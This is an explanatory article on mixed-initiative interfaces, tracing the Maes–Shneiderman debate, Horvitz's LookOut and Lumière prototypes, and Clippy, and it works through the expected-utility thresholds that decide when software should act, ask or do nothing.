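# Mixed-initiative interfaces and the decision-theoretic question of when software should act on its own

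## What a mixed-initiative interface is and where the idea came from

A mixed-initiative interface lets either the user or the software take the next step in a shared task. Suppose a colleague emails the user to propose a meeting on Thursday afternoon. The email program could create the appointment at once, ask the user whether to create it, or leave the user to open the calendar by hand. Any of these can be a mistake. The user may have to delete an unwanted appointment, answer a question that breaks their concentration, or do a chore that the software could have done in a second.

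In the late 1990s Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that software should make this choice by calculation. It would estimate how likely the user is to want the help, assign a value to each possible outcome, and take the option with the best value on average.

The term predates the proposal. Carbonell (1970) used it to describe teaching programs in *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*, a doctoral thesis at MIT. Conventional teaching programs worked through text, questions and expected answers that a teacher had entered in advance. Carbonell wanted programs to use a network of facts, concepts and procedures instead, so that they could compose their own questions and also answer the student's.

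By 1999 researchers were using "mixed-initiative" for more than conversation. Marti Hearst's introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, described a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. Horvitz described it as "an efficient, natural interleaving of contributions by users and automated services", a phrase Ferguson and Allen (2005) quote with approval. They give the telephone menu as a system that isn't mixed-initiative, because it controls the exchange too rigidly to be working with the caller. A calendar program that only waits for clicks isn't mixed-initiative either, because it leaves all the initiative to the user.

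### The argument between Maes and Shneiderman

Horvitz was responding to a dispute between Pattie Maes and Ben Shneiderman that had already drawn large conference audiences. Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built interface agents, programs that learn a person's habits and act on that person's behalf. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, sees the effect immediately and can reverse it. In the position statements in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes said that under direct manipulation "nothing happens unless a person gives commands".

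Shneiderman and Maes debated twice in early 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts that autumn as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). Maes's best argument was that people have to delegate once their workload passes a certain point, as they already do to assistants and travel agents. Twenty years earlier, she said, a computer held only what its owner had put there, and nothing moved unless the owner moved it. The Web was vast, disorderly and constantly changing, and its users were no longer trained professionals. Kasbah, a program from her laboratory, let a user hand over the sale of a second-hand CD with instructions to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and hold out until near the end of two months. She argued that a better interface would not remove the need to delegate, because people do not want to do some tasks at all. She said, for example, that she would not repair her car's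 engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

Shneiderman replied with demonstrations. One showed the records of 4,700 young offenders as points on a single screen, with age along one axis and the number of days until a treatment decision along the other. His group at first took the odd yellow lines across the display for a bug, but clicking on them revealed drug arrests, all from one county on one day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate patterns that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. His deeper objection was that talk of autonomous agents encourages everyone to treat the computer as the responsible party, whereas users who can predict what a system will do can take responsibility for how they use it. He pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do switch it off and may lose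 its help in an emergency.

When an audience member asked about such settings, Maes said that she had deliberately avoided them in her work. An agent that suggests the wrong web page does little harm, and she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. So much of the disagreement came from the two researchers having different errors in mind. CHI 97's *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), the press release for the second debate, had also acknowledged that successful agents were "very rare today", so Maes was defending what agents might become against a technique that had already been in use for two decades.

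Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than their debate's billing implied. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and imagined a version of Shneiderman's film-search display in which an agent highlighted films the user might like. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that adaptive algorithms could run out of sight, as they do in a car engine, as long as the controls stayed predictable. Both said that the successful agents of the time were not animated characters.

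The question remains open. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) traces today's AI agents back to this debate and to Horvitz's scheduling work, and uses Clippy, Microsoft's much-disliked paperclip assistant, as a warning. Maes and Shneiderman are due to resume the argument at the UIST conference on 4 November 2026. According to the conference's announcement, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), neither side won: direct manipulation remained the basis of graphical and touch interfaces, and agents arrived under other names, such as recommender systems. Maes is still optimistic about delegation, but she complains, as Rogers reports in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, that engineers optimise current systems technically and neglect the people who use them. Shneiderman, in the *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, now accepts a request in ordinary language as a starting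 point, as long as a panel of buttons and sliders comes with it.

### Horvitz's proposal and LookOut

Horvitz thought each camp was ignoring what the other had built. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), he warned both against using elaborate reasoning to make up for a bad design and against refusing automation where it would save people real work. He wrote that existing agents guessed badly at what users wanted, took too little account of the costs and benefits of acting, acted at bad times, and gave users few ways to steer them or correct the results.

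Maes's own laboratory had already built an agent that chose between acting, suggesting and keeping quiet. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, described a program that learned to handle meeting invitations by recording what its user did with earlier ones. For each new invitation, it predicted the user's response and computed a confidence score from similar past cases. Above a "tell-me" threshold, it offered the prediction as a suggestion. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and logged the action in a report. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. Horvitz's main addition was a way to work out where such thresholds should lie from the value of the possible outcomes.

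His prototype, LookOut, ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message or returned to one it had not yet analysed, LookOut read the header, subject and body. A text classifier used the wording to estimate the probability that this user would want to see the calendar or schedule something. LookOut then compared the estimate with two thresholds to decide whether to act, ask or wait.

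If LookOut acted, it searched the message for a date and time. It could interpret phrases such as "later in the week" or "grab lunch", and it counted from the day the sender wrote, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. When it could not find a definite time, it displayed the relevant day, week or month instead. Without LookOut, the user had to open the calendar, find the day, and type in the times and the subject. Horvitz pointed out that even a wrong guess left the user near the right place in the calendar.

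Users could run LookOut in several ways. In manual mode, it did nothing until they clicked an icon at the edge of the screen. They could set a red check mark to appear on the icon whenever LookOut would have acted on its own, and hovering over the icon showed a summary of what it would have done. In the basic automated mode, LookOut opened and filled in Outlook's windows unprompted, using ordinary dialog boxes when it needed an answer.

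The third mode added an animated character that spoke and listened, a striking choice given what Maes and Shneiderman had agreed two years before. When the estimated chance that the user wanted help was high, the character announced that it had prepared a calendar view or a tentative appointment. When the chance was lower, it asked first. The user could tell it to go ahead with "sure" or "do it", or dismiss it with "nah" or "go away", in which case it nodded and vanished. If the user said nothing, it waited, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The wait depended on how likely the user was to want help, and was longer if the character heard a "hmm". Horvitz's model was a courteous butler who makes an occasional useful suggestion and notices when his employer is too busy to reply. LookOut also delayed its offers according to a model of how long people spend reading a message before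 they want to schedule anything.

Microsoft showed LookOut in a national television commercial in 1998, according to its research page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Evidence that the system helped people is hard to find. Shneiderman had ended the 1997 debate by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks, but the 1999 paper does not compare people scheduling meetings with and without LookOut. Its claim that LookOut saves effort rests on Horvitz's description of the steps the system removed.

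### The twelve principles

The paper is best known for its twelve principles, which the table groups by the problem each one addresses. The numbers are from Horvitz's original list, which is not grouped.

| Problem | Principle |
|---|---|
| Is the help worth having? | 1. Automate a task only where the result is a real improvement on doing it by hand. |
| What does the user want? | 2. Treat the user's goal as uncertain, and make use of that uncertainty. |
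| | 5. Ask the user when an important doubt remains, but count the cost of bothering them for nothing. |
| When and how should the software step in? | 3. Consider what the user is attending to, and whether waiting would make the help less distracting. |
| | 4. Choose the action by weighing its costs and benefits against the uncertainty. |
| | 10. Behave with the manners people expect of a considerate assistant. |
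| How can the user recover from an error? | 6. Let the user start or stop the service directly and quickly. |
| | 7. Keep wrong guesses cheap, for instance with offers that expire and are easy to wave away. |
| | 8. When unsure, do less and do it correctly. |
| | 9. Expect the user to finish or correct the result, and make that easy. |
| How can the software improve? | 11. Keep a memory of recent exchanges, so that the user can refer back to them. |
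| | 12. Go on learning about the user's goals and needs by observation. |

Horvitz says these principles "show promise", and he did not test them individually. Principles 2 to 5 rely on decision theory, but some of the others do not. A designer could supply an off switch, an expiring offer and an editable draft without computing any probabilities. Shneiderman could have accepted most of the group on errors unchanged. That group is the largest, which fits the paper's assumption that software will often guess wrong.

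### Expected utility in plain words

A probability here is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is, given the available evidence. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the user, and Horvitz also puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. It is the average utility of making the same choice in many similar cases.

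In the example of the email about Thursday, using invented numbers, the software estimates a probability of 0.7 that the reader wants an appointment. Creating one has a utility of 1 if the reader wants it and 0.2 if they don't and have to delete it. The expected utility of acting is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.76. Doing nothing has a utility of 0.4 if the reader wants the appointment and has to make it by hand, and 1 if they don't want one, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.58. Asking first is a small nuisance either way, with a utility of 0.8 if the reader wants the appointment and 0.7 if they don't. Its expected utility is 0.77, slightly higher than that of acting. At a probability of 0.9, acting would clearly be the best choice, and at 0.4 the software should do nothing.

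Much of the 1997 debate can be restated in these numbers. Maes chose tasks where an unwanted action does little harm, which corresponds to raising the 0.2. If it rises to 0.8, acting is the best choice even at a probability of 0.4. Shneiderman's objection applies to the 0.7, since he did not believe that software could work out people's intentions so easily. He was also concerned about users' sense of accomplishment. Someone who likes to feel that they did the job themselves loses a little even when the appointment is correct, so a designer could lower the 1.

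Predictability is harder to include in the calculation, because it depends on how a program behaves over hundreds of emails, and a value attached to one outcome of one email doesn't capture that. LookOut handled it outside the calculation, by giving users who cared about it the manual mode and the red check mark on the icon.

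## Estimating what the user wants

In the Thursday email example, the software already had its probability of 0.7. Horvitz writes this quantity as p(G|E), the probability that the user has goal G given the evidence E, and his decision rule depends on it. His group had been looking for ways to obtain such numbers since 1993, in a project called Lumière that tried to work out what Excel users needed help with. The team showed a prototype to Microsoft's Office division in January 1994, and Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) described the research in *The Lumiere Project*.

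The team distinguished users' goals from their needs. A goal is the task that has the user's attention, such as making a chart. A need is information or an automated action that would reduce the time or effort required to reach the goal. Someone who has already made a hundred charts can have the goal of making another without needing help.

### What human experts could tell by watching

Before building their models, the researchers wanted to know whether a person could work out what a user wanted. They ran a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which people believe they are dealing with a machine while a hidden human produces its replies. They gave participants with varying experience of Excel a set of spreadsheet tasks and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally guess how to help. In fact, an expert in a separate, sound-isolated room watched the participant's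 screen and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor. The researchers did not tell the experts what the tasks were. They filmed the participants and experts, who all thought aloud as they worked.

The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they found it hard. They were usually unsure about the goal and about which advice would be worth giving, and sometimes they recognized the goal suddenly after being confused. Participants read the advice closely, even though they knew the system was experimental. When the advice was wrong, they often got distracted and began trying out the feature it described. The expert then took this as a sign that the guess had been right and sent more advice in the same direction. With practice, the experts became more cautious, breaking their advice into small steps and beginning it with "if you are trying to do x".

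Horvitz and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor the rate of correct guesses, so we can't tell from their account how accurately a human observer guesses what a user wants. But the false confirmation is a problem for any system that learns from its users' reactions. People may follow a suggestion they did not want, so software that counts every accepted suggestion as a success will become more confident in its wrong guesses.

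### From mouse movements to probabilities

The study also showed the researchers which behaviour to look for. They sorted the useful clues into six kinds.

| Kind of clue | What the software might observe |
|---|---|
| Search | The user opens several menus, scrolls through text or clicks on things that do nothing. |
| Focus of attention | The user selects an object or lingers on one part of the document. |
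| Introspection | The user pauses suddenly after a burst of activity, or slows down sharply. |
| Undesired effects | The user undoes an action, or closes a dialog box without using it. |
| Inefficient commands | The user takes a long route to something that has a shortcut. |
| Content | The document has a structure typical of a particular task. |

The team mostly set the last kind aside in its first systems, because using it would have required detailed knowledge of what documents mean.

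Excel did not make any of this behaviour available to other programs. With help from Excel's developers, the team designed a special version that sent out a stream of small events, such as a menu opening, a dialog box closing or the user selecting a chart. A single event means little, so the researchers wrote a language for combining these "atomic" events into "modelled" events that describe what a person is doing. Its operators let a designer specify that an event had happened a certain number of times within t seconds, that several events had happened in a particular order, or that the user had done nothing for at least t seconds. The team used these operators to define patterns called "menu surfing", "mouse meandering" and "menu jitter". Saving a file from the toolbar or from the keyboard counted as the same event, and the software could stretch or shrink its time limits to match each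 person's pace.

The modelled events then went into a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that generally run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given the variables that point to it. In a small example from Horvitz and colleagues, a person who would welcome help is more likely to pause after activity and more likely to have searched through several menus. The difficulty of the task and the person's expertise affect whether they would welcome help. People also pause when something unrelated distracts them, so distraction has its own arrow to the pause. If the software had evidence that the user was distracted, the pause would be weaker evidence that the user was stuck.

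The Excel model covered about 40 problems. The researchers built it with experts, who estimated the probabilities. Learning such models from logs of real use was still in progress in 1998.

### One update, worked through

The network reasons backwards, from the behaviour to its likely cause, using Bayes' rule:

p(G|E) = p(E|G) p(G) / [p(E|G) p(G) + p(E|¬G) p(¬G)]

Here p(G) is the probability before the new evidence, and ¬G means that the user does not have the goal. In the following example, G is "the user would welcome help now", and the numbers are illustrative, not taken from Lumière.

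Suppose that people working with a spreadsheet would welcome help in 200 of 2,000 moments, or 10%, and that they search through menus in 40% of those moments and 5% of the others. That makes 80 searches when help would be welcome and 90 when it would not. When the software detects a menu search, it should therefore raise its estimate of the probability that the user would welcome help from 0.10 to 80/170, or 0.47.

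Now the user also pauses. Suppose people pause in 60% of the moments when they would welcome help and in 30% of the others, whether or not they have been searching. That leaves 48 of the 80 moments when help would be welcome and 27 of the 90 when it would not. The probability that the user would welcome help rises to 48/75, or 0.64.

The answer depends heavily on the starting probability. If people would welcome help in just 1% of moments, the same search and pause would raise the probability to only 0.14.

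Evidence also goes stale, since a menu search from several minutes ago may belong to a problem the user has already solved. The researchers considered modelling how goals change over time, but this makes the calculation much more complex. A simpler method, which they found useful in practice, was to estimate only the present goal and let old clues fade. For some clues, experts chose a horizon, which is the time or number of actions for which the clue keeps its full weight, and a rate of decay after that, sometimes as a half-life counted in user actions. As a clue decays, its probabilities move towards those for never having observed it. In the example, the 40% and 5% for a menu search would move towards 60% and 95%, the chances of seeing no search. Halfway there, both figures are 50%, so the search favours neither possibility, and without the pause the estimate is back at 0.10.

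### Words, and whether help is welcome

If the user typed a question, Lumière analysed the wording with a second Bayesian model, which recognised about 600 terms and estimated how relevant they were to each area of help. It then combined the probabilities from the words with those from the user's actions by weighted multiplication. The question could therefore single out one problem from several that fitted the actions equally well.

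A ranking of likely problems does not show whether the user wants help. A user who is obviously making a chart may be managing well, and it can be obvious that a user is stuck even when nobody could guess why. Lumière therefore computed a separate probability that the user wanted help at that moment, and offered help unprompted only when this probability passed a threshold the user had set. In one demonstration, a user searched through several menus, selected the entire spreadsheet and paused, and then a small window of suggestions appeared.

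Horvitz's web page about the research, *Lumiere Project*, describes the "volume control" in that window, a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more" that moved the threshold. Users could keep typing in the spreadsheet while the window was open, and it closed with a short apology if they ignored it. Lumière did not repeat the offer until its ranking of likely topics had changed. It also kept a lasting profile of the tasks each user had completed and the help topics they had read, which it could use to adjust its estimates. At the end of a session, it could recommend reading on recurring problems.

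All of this worked in a prototype, but Horvitz and colleagues do not report how often its top suggestion was right, or whether people wanted help in about 70% of the cases where it computed a probability of 0.7.

### LookOut's classifier and the need for calibration

LookOut's task was easier because it dealt with one goal instead of 40 and used the text of an email instead of mouse movements. Horvitz initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. He had also explored a simple Bayesian text classifier, but the version he described in 1999 used a linear support vector machine. This method gives a weight to each feature of the text, such as the presence of a particular word, and adds up the weights of the features in a message. Words like "lunch" and "Thursday" might raise the total, and "unsubscribe" might lower it. Training chooses the weights that leave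 the widest gap between the two groups of examples. Horvitz also added text features tailored to scheduling.

A message with a total score of 2 looks more like a scheduling message than one with a score of 1, but the score alone does not show how often people who read such messages then open their calendars. The usual remedy is to use messages with known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. LookOut's classifier did produce a likelihood between 0 and 1, though Horvitz does not describe the conversion.

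A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, users should want to schedule something for about 70% of the messages it rates at 0.7. LookOut needs calibrated probabilities because it compares them with thresholds. Suppose it gives 0.9 to messages for which the user wants an appointment only 60% of the time. It may still rank every message correctly and do very well on a ranking test. But with the utilities from the Thursday example, it would create the appointment without asking. At the true probability, that has an expected utility of 0.68, compared with 0.76 for asking first.

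The training set is a likely source of such errors. Half of its messages concerned scheduling, a much larger share than in most people's inboxes. If the real share is one in 20, a message that should get a probability of 0.8 in the balanced set should get only about 0.17 in the inbox, because the inbox has many more irrelevant messages that might contain the same words. Horvitz mentions no correction for this and reports no test of calibration. LookOut's continued training on each user's own mail could have reduced the error if the program learned from messages in their natural proportions.

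Users who thought LookOut acted too often could also compensate by raising its thresholds, much as Lumière's users could move the slider. This works as long as the software overestimates the chance that the user wants help by a similar amount for every message. If it overestimates that chance for newsletters and underestimates it for notes from the user's manager, no single threshold will suit both.

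Besides being calibrated, the estimates have to differ between the messages that matter and those that don't. In an inbox where one message in 20 concerns scheduling, a classifier that gave every message a probability of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

### What became of Lumière in the Office Assistant

A descendant of Lumière reached the public in January 1997 as the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97. Its default character was a paperclip named Clippit, better known as Clippy. As Horvitz and colleagues describe it, the product differed from the prototype in most of the respects this approach depends on.

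| | Lumière prototype | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| User's skill | Lasting profile of tasks and help topics | No profile |
| User's actions | Patterns built up over time | A few simple actions, and only the most recent |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed without that evidence |
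| Unrequested help | Offered when a probability passed the user's threshold | Not governed by probability or expected utility |

According to Horvitz and colleagues, users could get the results of the Bayesian inference only by asking for help. Yet people remember Clippy for appearing unasked to tell them they seemed to be writing a letter.

Both accounts are correct, because the Assistant contained two systems. Horvitz explains that the Office team put a relatively simple rule-based system on top of the Bayesian one, and that these rules made the character appear with tips. His group heard about the plan beforehand and worried that the tips would distract people.

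Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gives a consistent account. In the Microsoft blog post *More about learning from the past*, he wrote that the statistical model made its suggestions when the user clicked on the character. Someone who chose Print, cancelled, chose Print again and then clicked on the character would be offered help with printing. He later told Notion, a software company, that Clippy had some rule-based logic and a lot of Bayesian reasoning. The letter tip needed no Bayesian reasoning. He recalls in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his memoir Hardcore Software, that it appeared when someone started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return.

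Salon (1997) reported that Microsoft was promoting the Assistant as a feature that watched what users did so that it could suggest help before they asked. This publicity blurred the difference between Lumière, which had been designed to do that by calculation, and Office 97, which did it by following rules.

Sinofsky calls the letter tip "really *the* mistake". The guess behind it was probably right most of the time, since a person who types "Dear" and a name at the top of a blank page is usually writing a letter, but that doesn't mean they want help. Those who accepted got what Sinofsky describes as an incredibly complicated wizard, with many options that mostly went unused. In Lumière's terms, the user very likely had the goal but not the need. A profile could have helped distinguish the two by lowering the estimated need for people who had already written plenty of letters.

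### Why people disliked it

By 1998 Microsoft wanted evidence that Clippy could be improved. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher whose work on people's social responses to computers had influenced the character, told the bookseller Powell's that the company had asked him for it. Microsoft (2001) announced that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, and a product manager said the new version was so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary.

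Bad timing was only part of the problem with Clippy. In his Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz found that people's responses to such agents depended on how the agent looked, how it was labeled and whether it followed ordinary etiquette. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he interviewed Word users, ran an experiment with different agents and called Clippy "almost a textbook case of what not to do" when designing one.

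A later experiment also points to the character. Mental Floss' *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy* reports that people enjoyed a computer game less when their helper was humanlike than when it was faceless. The researchers' explanation was that a humanlike helper can make players feel less in control. This is close to Shneiderman's concern about the user's sense of accomplishment, and it would also apply to LookOut's talking butler.

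Unrequested help from a competent source seems to have been less of a problem. Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, in *Be Quiet?*, had people learn an unfamiliar text editor using a paper manual, an assistant that answered spoken questions, or an assistant that also volunteered suggestions. The 49 participants were undergraduates from outside computer science, and a hidden person played the assistant. The three groups did about equally well on completion time, number of commands and later recall of the commands. People in both assistant groups felt strongly that the help was valuable, although the researchers had noted anecdotal reports that unprompted suggestions would seem intrusive. With about 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in performance.

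### Whether Clippy refutes the approach

Clippy, which critics of software that acts on guesses often cite, is weak evidence against Horvitz's proposal, because Office 97 did not compare a tip's expected value with how much it would disrupt the user. Sinofsky recalls that the Microsoft researcher who had contributed the Bayesian technology similarly told *The Economist* that the trouble came from using too little of it. This hurt Sinofsky, who considered the feature as much the researchers' work as his own team's.

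Clippy is not evidence for the proposal either, because Microsoft never released the full Lumière design and nobody knows whether users would have liked it. In Hardcore Software, Sinofsky says he thinks the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any given moment. Horvitz's defence does not answer this objection, which is about the difficulty of estimating goals. A better decision rule does not remove that difficulty. The Wizard-of-Oz study gives Sinofsky some support, since human experts struggled even with Excel alone. When clues are weak and people seldom want help, a well-calibrated system will rarely be confident enough to step in, so it would annoy fewer people than Clippy did but might not help many.

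The utilities could have been wrong too. In principle, a designer can subtract people's irritation with a cartoon paperclip from the utility of showing it. But the Office team had to estimate that irritation before release, and Sinofsky says that early testers praised the Assistant more often than most people would now believe. The hostile reactions came mainly from technically experienced users. A calculation based on the favourable tests would have underestimated the irritation.

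Researchers continued to pursue the probabilistic approach after Clippy. Hui and Boutilier (2006) argued that estimating a user's needs from observed behaviour had considerable advantages over hard-coded rules, and noted that few such systems explicitly modelled the features of the individual user. Clippy is remembered mainly as a joke. In *Intelligent Failures*, Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019) studied Clippy memes and proposed that Clippy is ideal for criticising today's assistants, because it was an early natural-language assistant that "fell critically short in its ability to actually assist".

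### Language models as goal estimators

Lumière's designers had to list their 40 problems in advance and obtain the probabilities from experts. A language model removes much of that labour. A developer can give it the email, the calendar and the user's last few requests, and ask what the user probably wants. But the model doesn't store a list of goals with their probabilities, so the developer has to extract p(G|E) some other way.

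One method estimates the user's intention from the probabilities a language model computes as it produces text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The developer gives the model a list of possible intentions labeled A, B and C, then reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Dividing each letter's probability by the sum of all three gives a distribution over the listed intentions. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers. The result can shift with the order and wording of the options, and it gives no probability to an intention the developer forgot to list.

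Asking the model to state a probability in words is simpler and works with any model. But the number is generated text like the rest of the model's output, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it matches an actual frequency.

A developer can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it generates answers, and group the answers that mean the same thing. If the model answers 14 times out of 20 that the reader wants an appointment on Thursday, the estimate is 0.7. This measures how consistent the model is, so a model that takes a sarcastic "great, another meeting" at face value every time will produce an estimate of 1 and be wrong.

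Each of these numbers needs the same check as LookOut's output, which means collecting cases, recording the estimates and finding out what the users wanted. Good calibration on exam questions would not be enough, because an exam question has a known answer and a user's intention may not. The Wizard-of-Oz study showed why accepted suggestions are a poor measure of what users wanted. Asking people to write down what they want before the model responds is more reliable, but it takes their time, and some of them will not have decided yet.

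If the estimates are consistently too high, a developer can correct them by fitting the same kind of S-shaped curve to recorded outcomes. The developer needs to refit the curve when the model, its instructions or the mix of tasks changes, because any of these can alter how the estimates relate to outcomes.

Differences between users are harder to correct for. Suppose that 70% of the people who write "sort out Thursday" want a meeting moved and 30% want it cancelled. A model that always gives moving it a probability of 0.7 is calibrated across all of them. But if one of those users always means "cancel", the model will favour the wrong action every time she writes the phrase. Only evidence about her, like the kind Lumière kept in its user profile, would improve the estimate.

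## Choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz derived LookOut's thresholds from the values of the possible outcomes, because even a calibrated goal probability is not enough to decide what LookOut should do with an email. If the probability is 0.6 that the user wants an appointment, creating one would be right more often than wrong, but it could still be a poor choice if an unwanted appointment does much more damage than a missing one.

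### The action threshold

Suppose for now that the software can only act or do nothing. The user either has the goal (G) or does not (¬G), so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz writes A for acting, ¬A for not acting and u for the utility of an outcome. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| | The user wants an appointment (G) | The user does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| The software creates one (A) | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0 |
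| The software does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.3 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 |

These numbers treat an unwanted appointment as a worse nuisance than the earlier Thursday example did, where it had a utility of 0.2.

Writing p for the goal probability p(G|E), the expected utilities are:

eu(A) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

With the numbers in the table, acting is worth p and doing nothing is worth 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the goal probability. Plotted against p, both are straight lines. The line for acting rises, the line for doing nothing falls, and they cross at the action threshold, which Horvitz calls p*.

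To find p*, set the two expected utilities equal and collect the terms. Acting gains u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) if the user has the goal. Call this the benefit of wanted help, which is 0.7 here. Acting loses u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) if the user does not have the goal. Call this the harm of unwanted help, which is 0.9. The lines cross where p × benefit equals (1 − p) × harm, so:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

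or, more briefly, harm / (harm + benefit). In the example this is 0.9/1.6, or 0.56. The software should create the appointment if the goal probability is above 0.56 and otherwise leave the user alone.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. It is 0.5 if they are equal and 0.75 if unwanted help does three times as much harm as wanted help does good. The formula assumes that both are positive. If the software does the job so badly that users would rather do it themselves, the benefit is negative and the software should never act, however likely it is that they want the job done. The requirement that the benefit be positive restates Horvitz's first principle, which is to automate only where the result is a real improvement.

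Medicine already had this rule in the classic model of Pauker and Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease compares treating with not treating, using the same two equations and four utilities. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) rearrange the same formula and write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment and H its harm. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%.

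### Adding a question

Horvitz then added the option of asking the user, which he calls dialog (D). Asking usually does less harm than acting if the user doesn't have the goal, because a question is easier to dismiss than an appointment. It is usually worth less than acting if the user does have the goal, because the user has to answer before getting any help. In the example, if u(D,G) is 0.85 and u(D,¬G) is 0.7, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.15p.

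This line is above the other two between 0.27, where it crosses the line for doing nothing, and 0.82, where it crosses the line for acting. The software should therefore do nothing below 0.27, ask between 0.27 and 0.82, and act above 0.82. The old threshold of 0.56 no longer matters, because at that probability asking is worth 0.78, while acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.56.

Doctors face a similar choice. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that Pauker and colleagues described a model with two thresholds in 1980. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the test threshold, treats without testing if it is above the treatment threshold, and orders a test if it is in between.

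The asking range depends heavily on how much a needless question annoys the user. If the user is busy and u(D,¬G) falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the range shrinks at both ends, to between 0.42 and 0.77. If u(D,¬G) falls below about 0.19, asking is never the best option, and the single threshold of 0.56 applies again.

At a goal probability of 0.8, the software would ask a user who has time to spare but act without asking for a busy one, which may seem odd. This happens because, in the example, being busy makes questions more annoying but doesn't make unwanted appointments more annoying. If being busy also lowers the utility of an unwanted appointment by 0.2, the upper end of the range for asking goes back to 0.82.

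| Situation | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software cannot ask | Below 0.56 | Never | Above 0.56 |
| The user has time for a question | Below 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.82 | Above 0.82 |
| The user is busy, and a needless question costs 0.2 more | Below 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.77 | Above 0.77 |
| The user is busy, and a needless question and an unwanted appointment each cost 0.2 more | Below 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.82 | Above 0.82 |

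A designer who lowers only the value of asking will therefore get software that interrupts busy people with fewer questions and more unrequested actions.

The two utilities for asking are also rather crude, because each uses a single number to represent everything that might follow the question, including the user's answer and what the software does next. A fuller calculation would derive the value of the question from its possible answers.

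### How circumstances move the thresholds

The utilities describe one situation, and Horvitz expected them to change with circumstances. He gives three examples. The illustrative numbers added below give each effect a size, using the simpler choice between acting and doing nothing.

An unwanted appointment window is less of a nuisance on a larger screen because it covers less of what the user is looking at. If u(A,¬G) rises from 0 to 0.3, the action threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.46. Unwanted help bothers a user more when they are deep in another task. If u(A,¬G) falls from 0 to −0.3, the threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.63. (The 0 to 1 scale is only a convenience, since the threshold depends on differences between utilities.) A user in a hurry loses more by having to do the job by hand. If u(¬A,G) falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

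Haste is a less clear example than the others. Someone rushing to a meeting would be glad to have the appointment made, but would also find it more annoying than usual to delete one they didn't want. Haste could therefore raise or lower the threshold, depending on which loss grows more. A designer can use the formula to see what to compare, but still has to find out how rushed people react.

### Letting users set the thresholds

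LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace them with their own, and the program would work out new thresholds. They could also set the two thresholds directly, one for asking and one for acting, much as users of Maes and Kozierok's agent had done.

Horvitz's patent on the method, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*, uses thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 as an example. A message with a probability of 0.6 falls between them, so the program would suggest an action and wait for the user's approval. A user who dislikes mistakes might allow automatic action only above 0.9, while one who has come to trust the program and is tired of confirming its suggestions might lower the threshold to 0.7.

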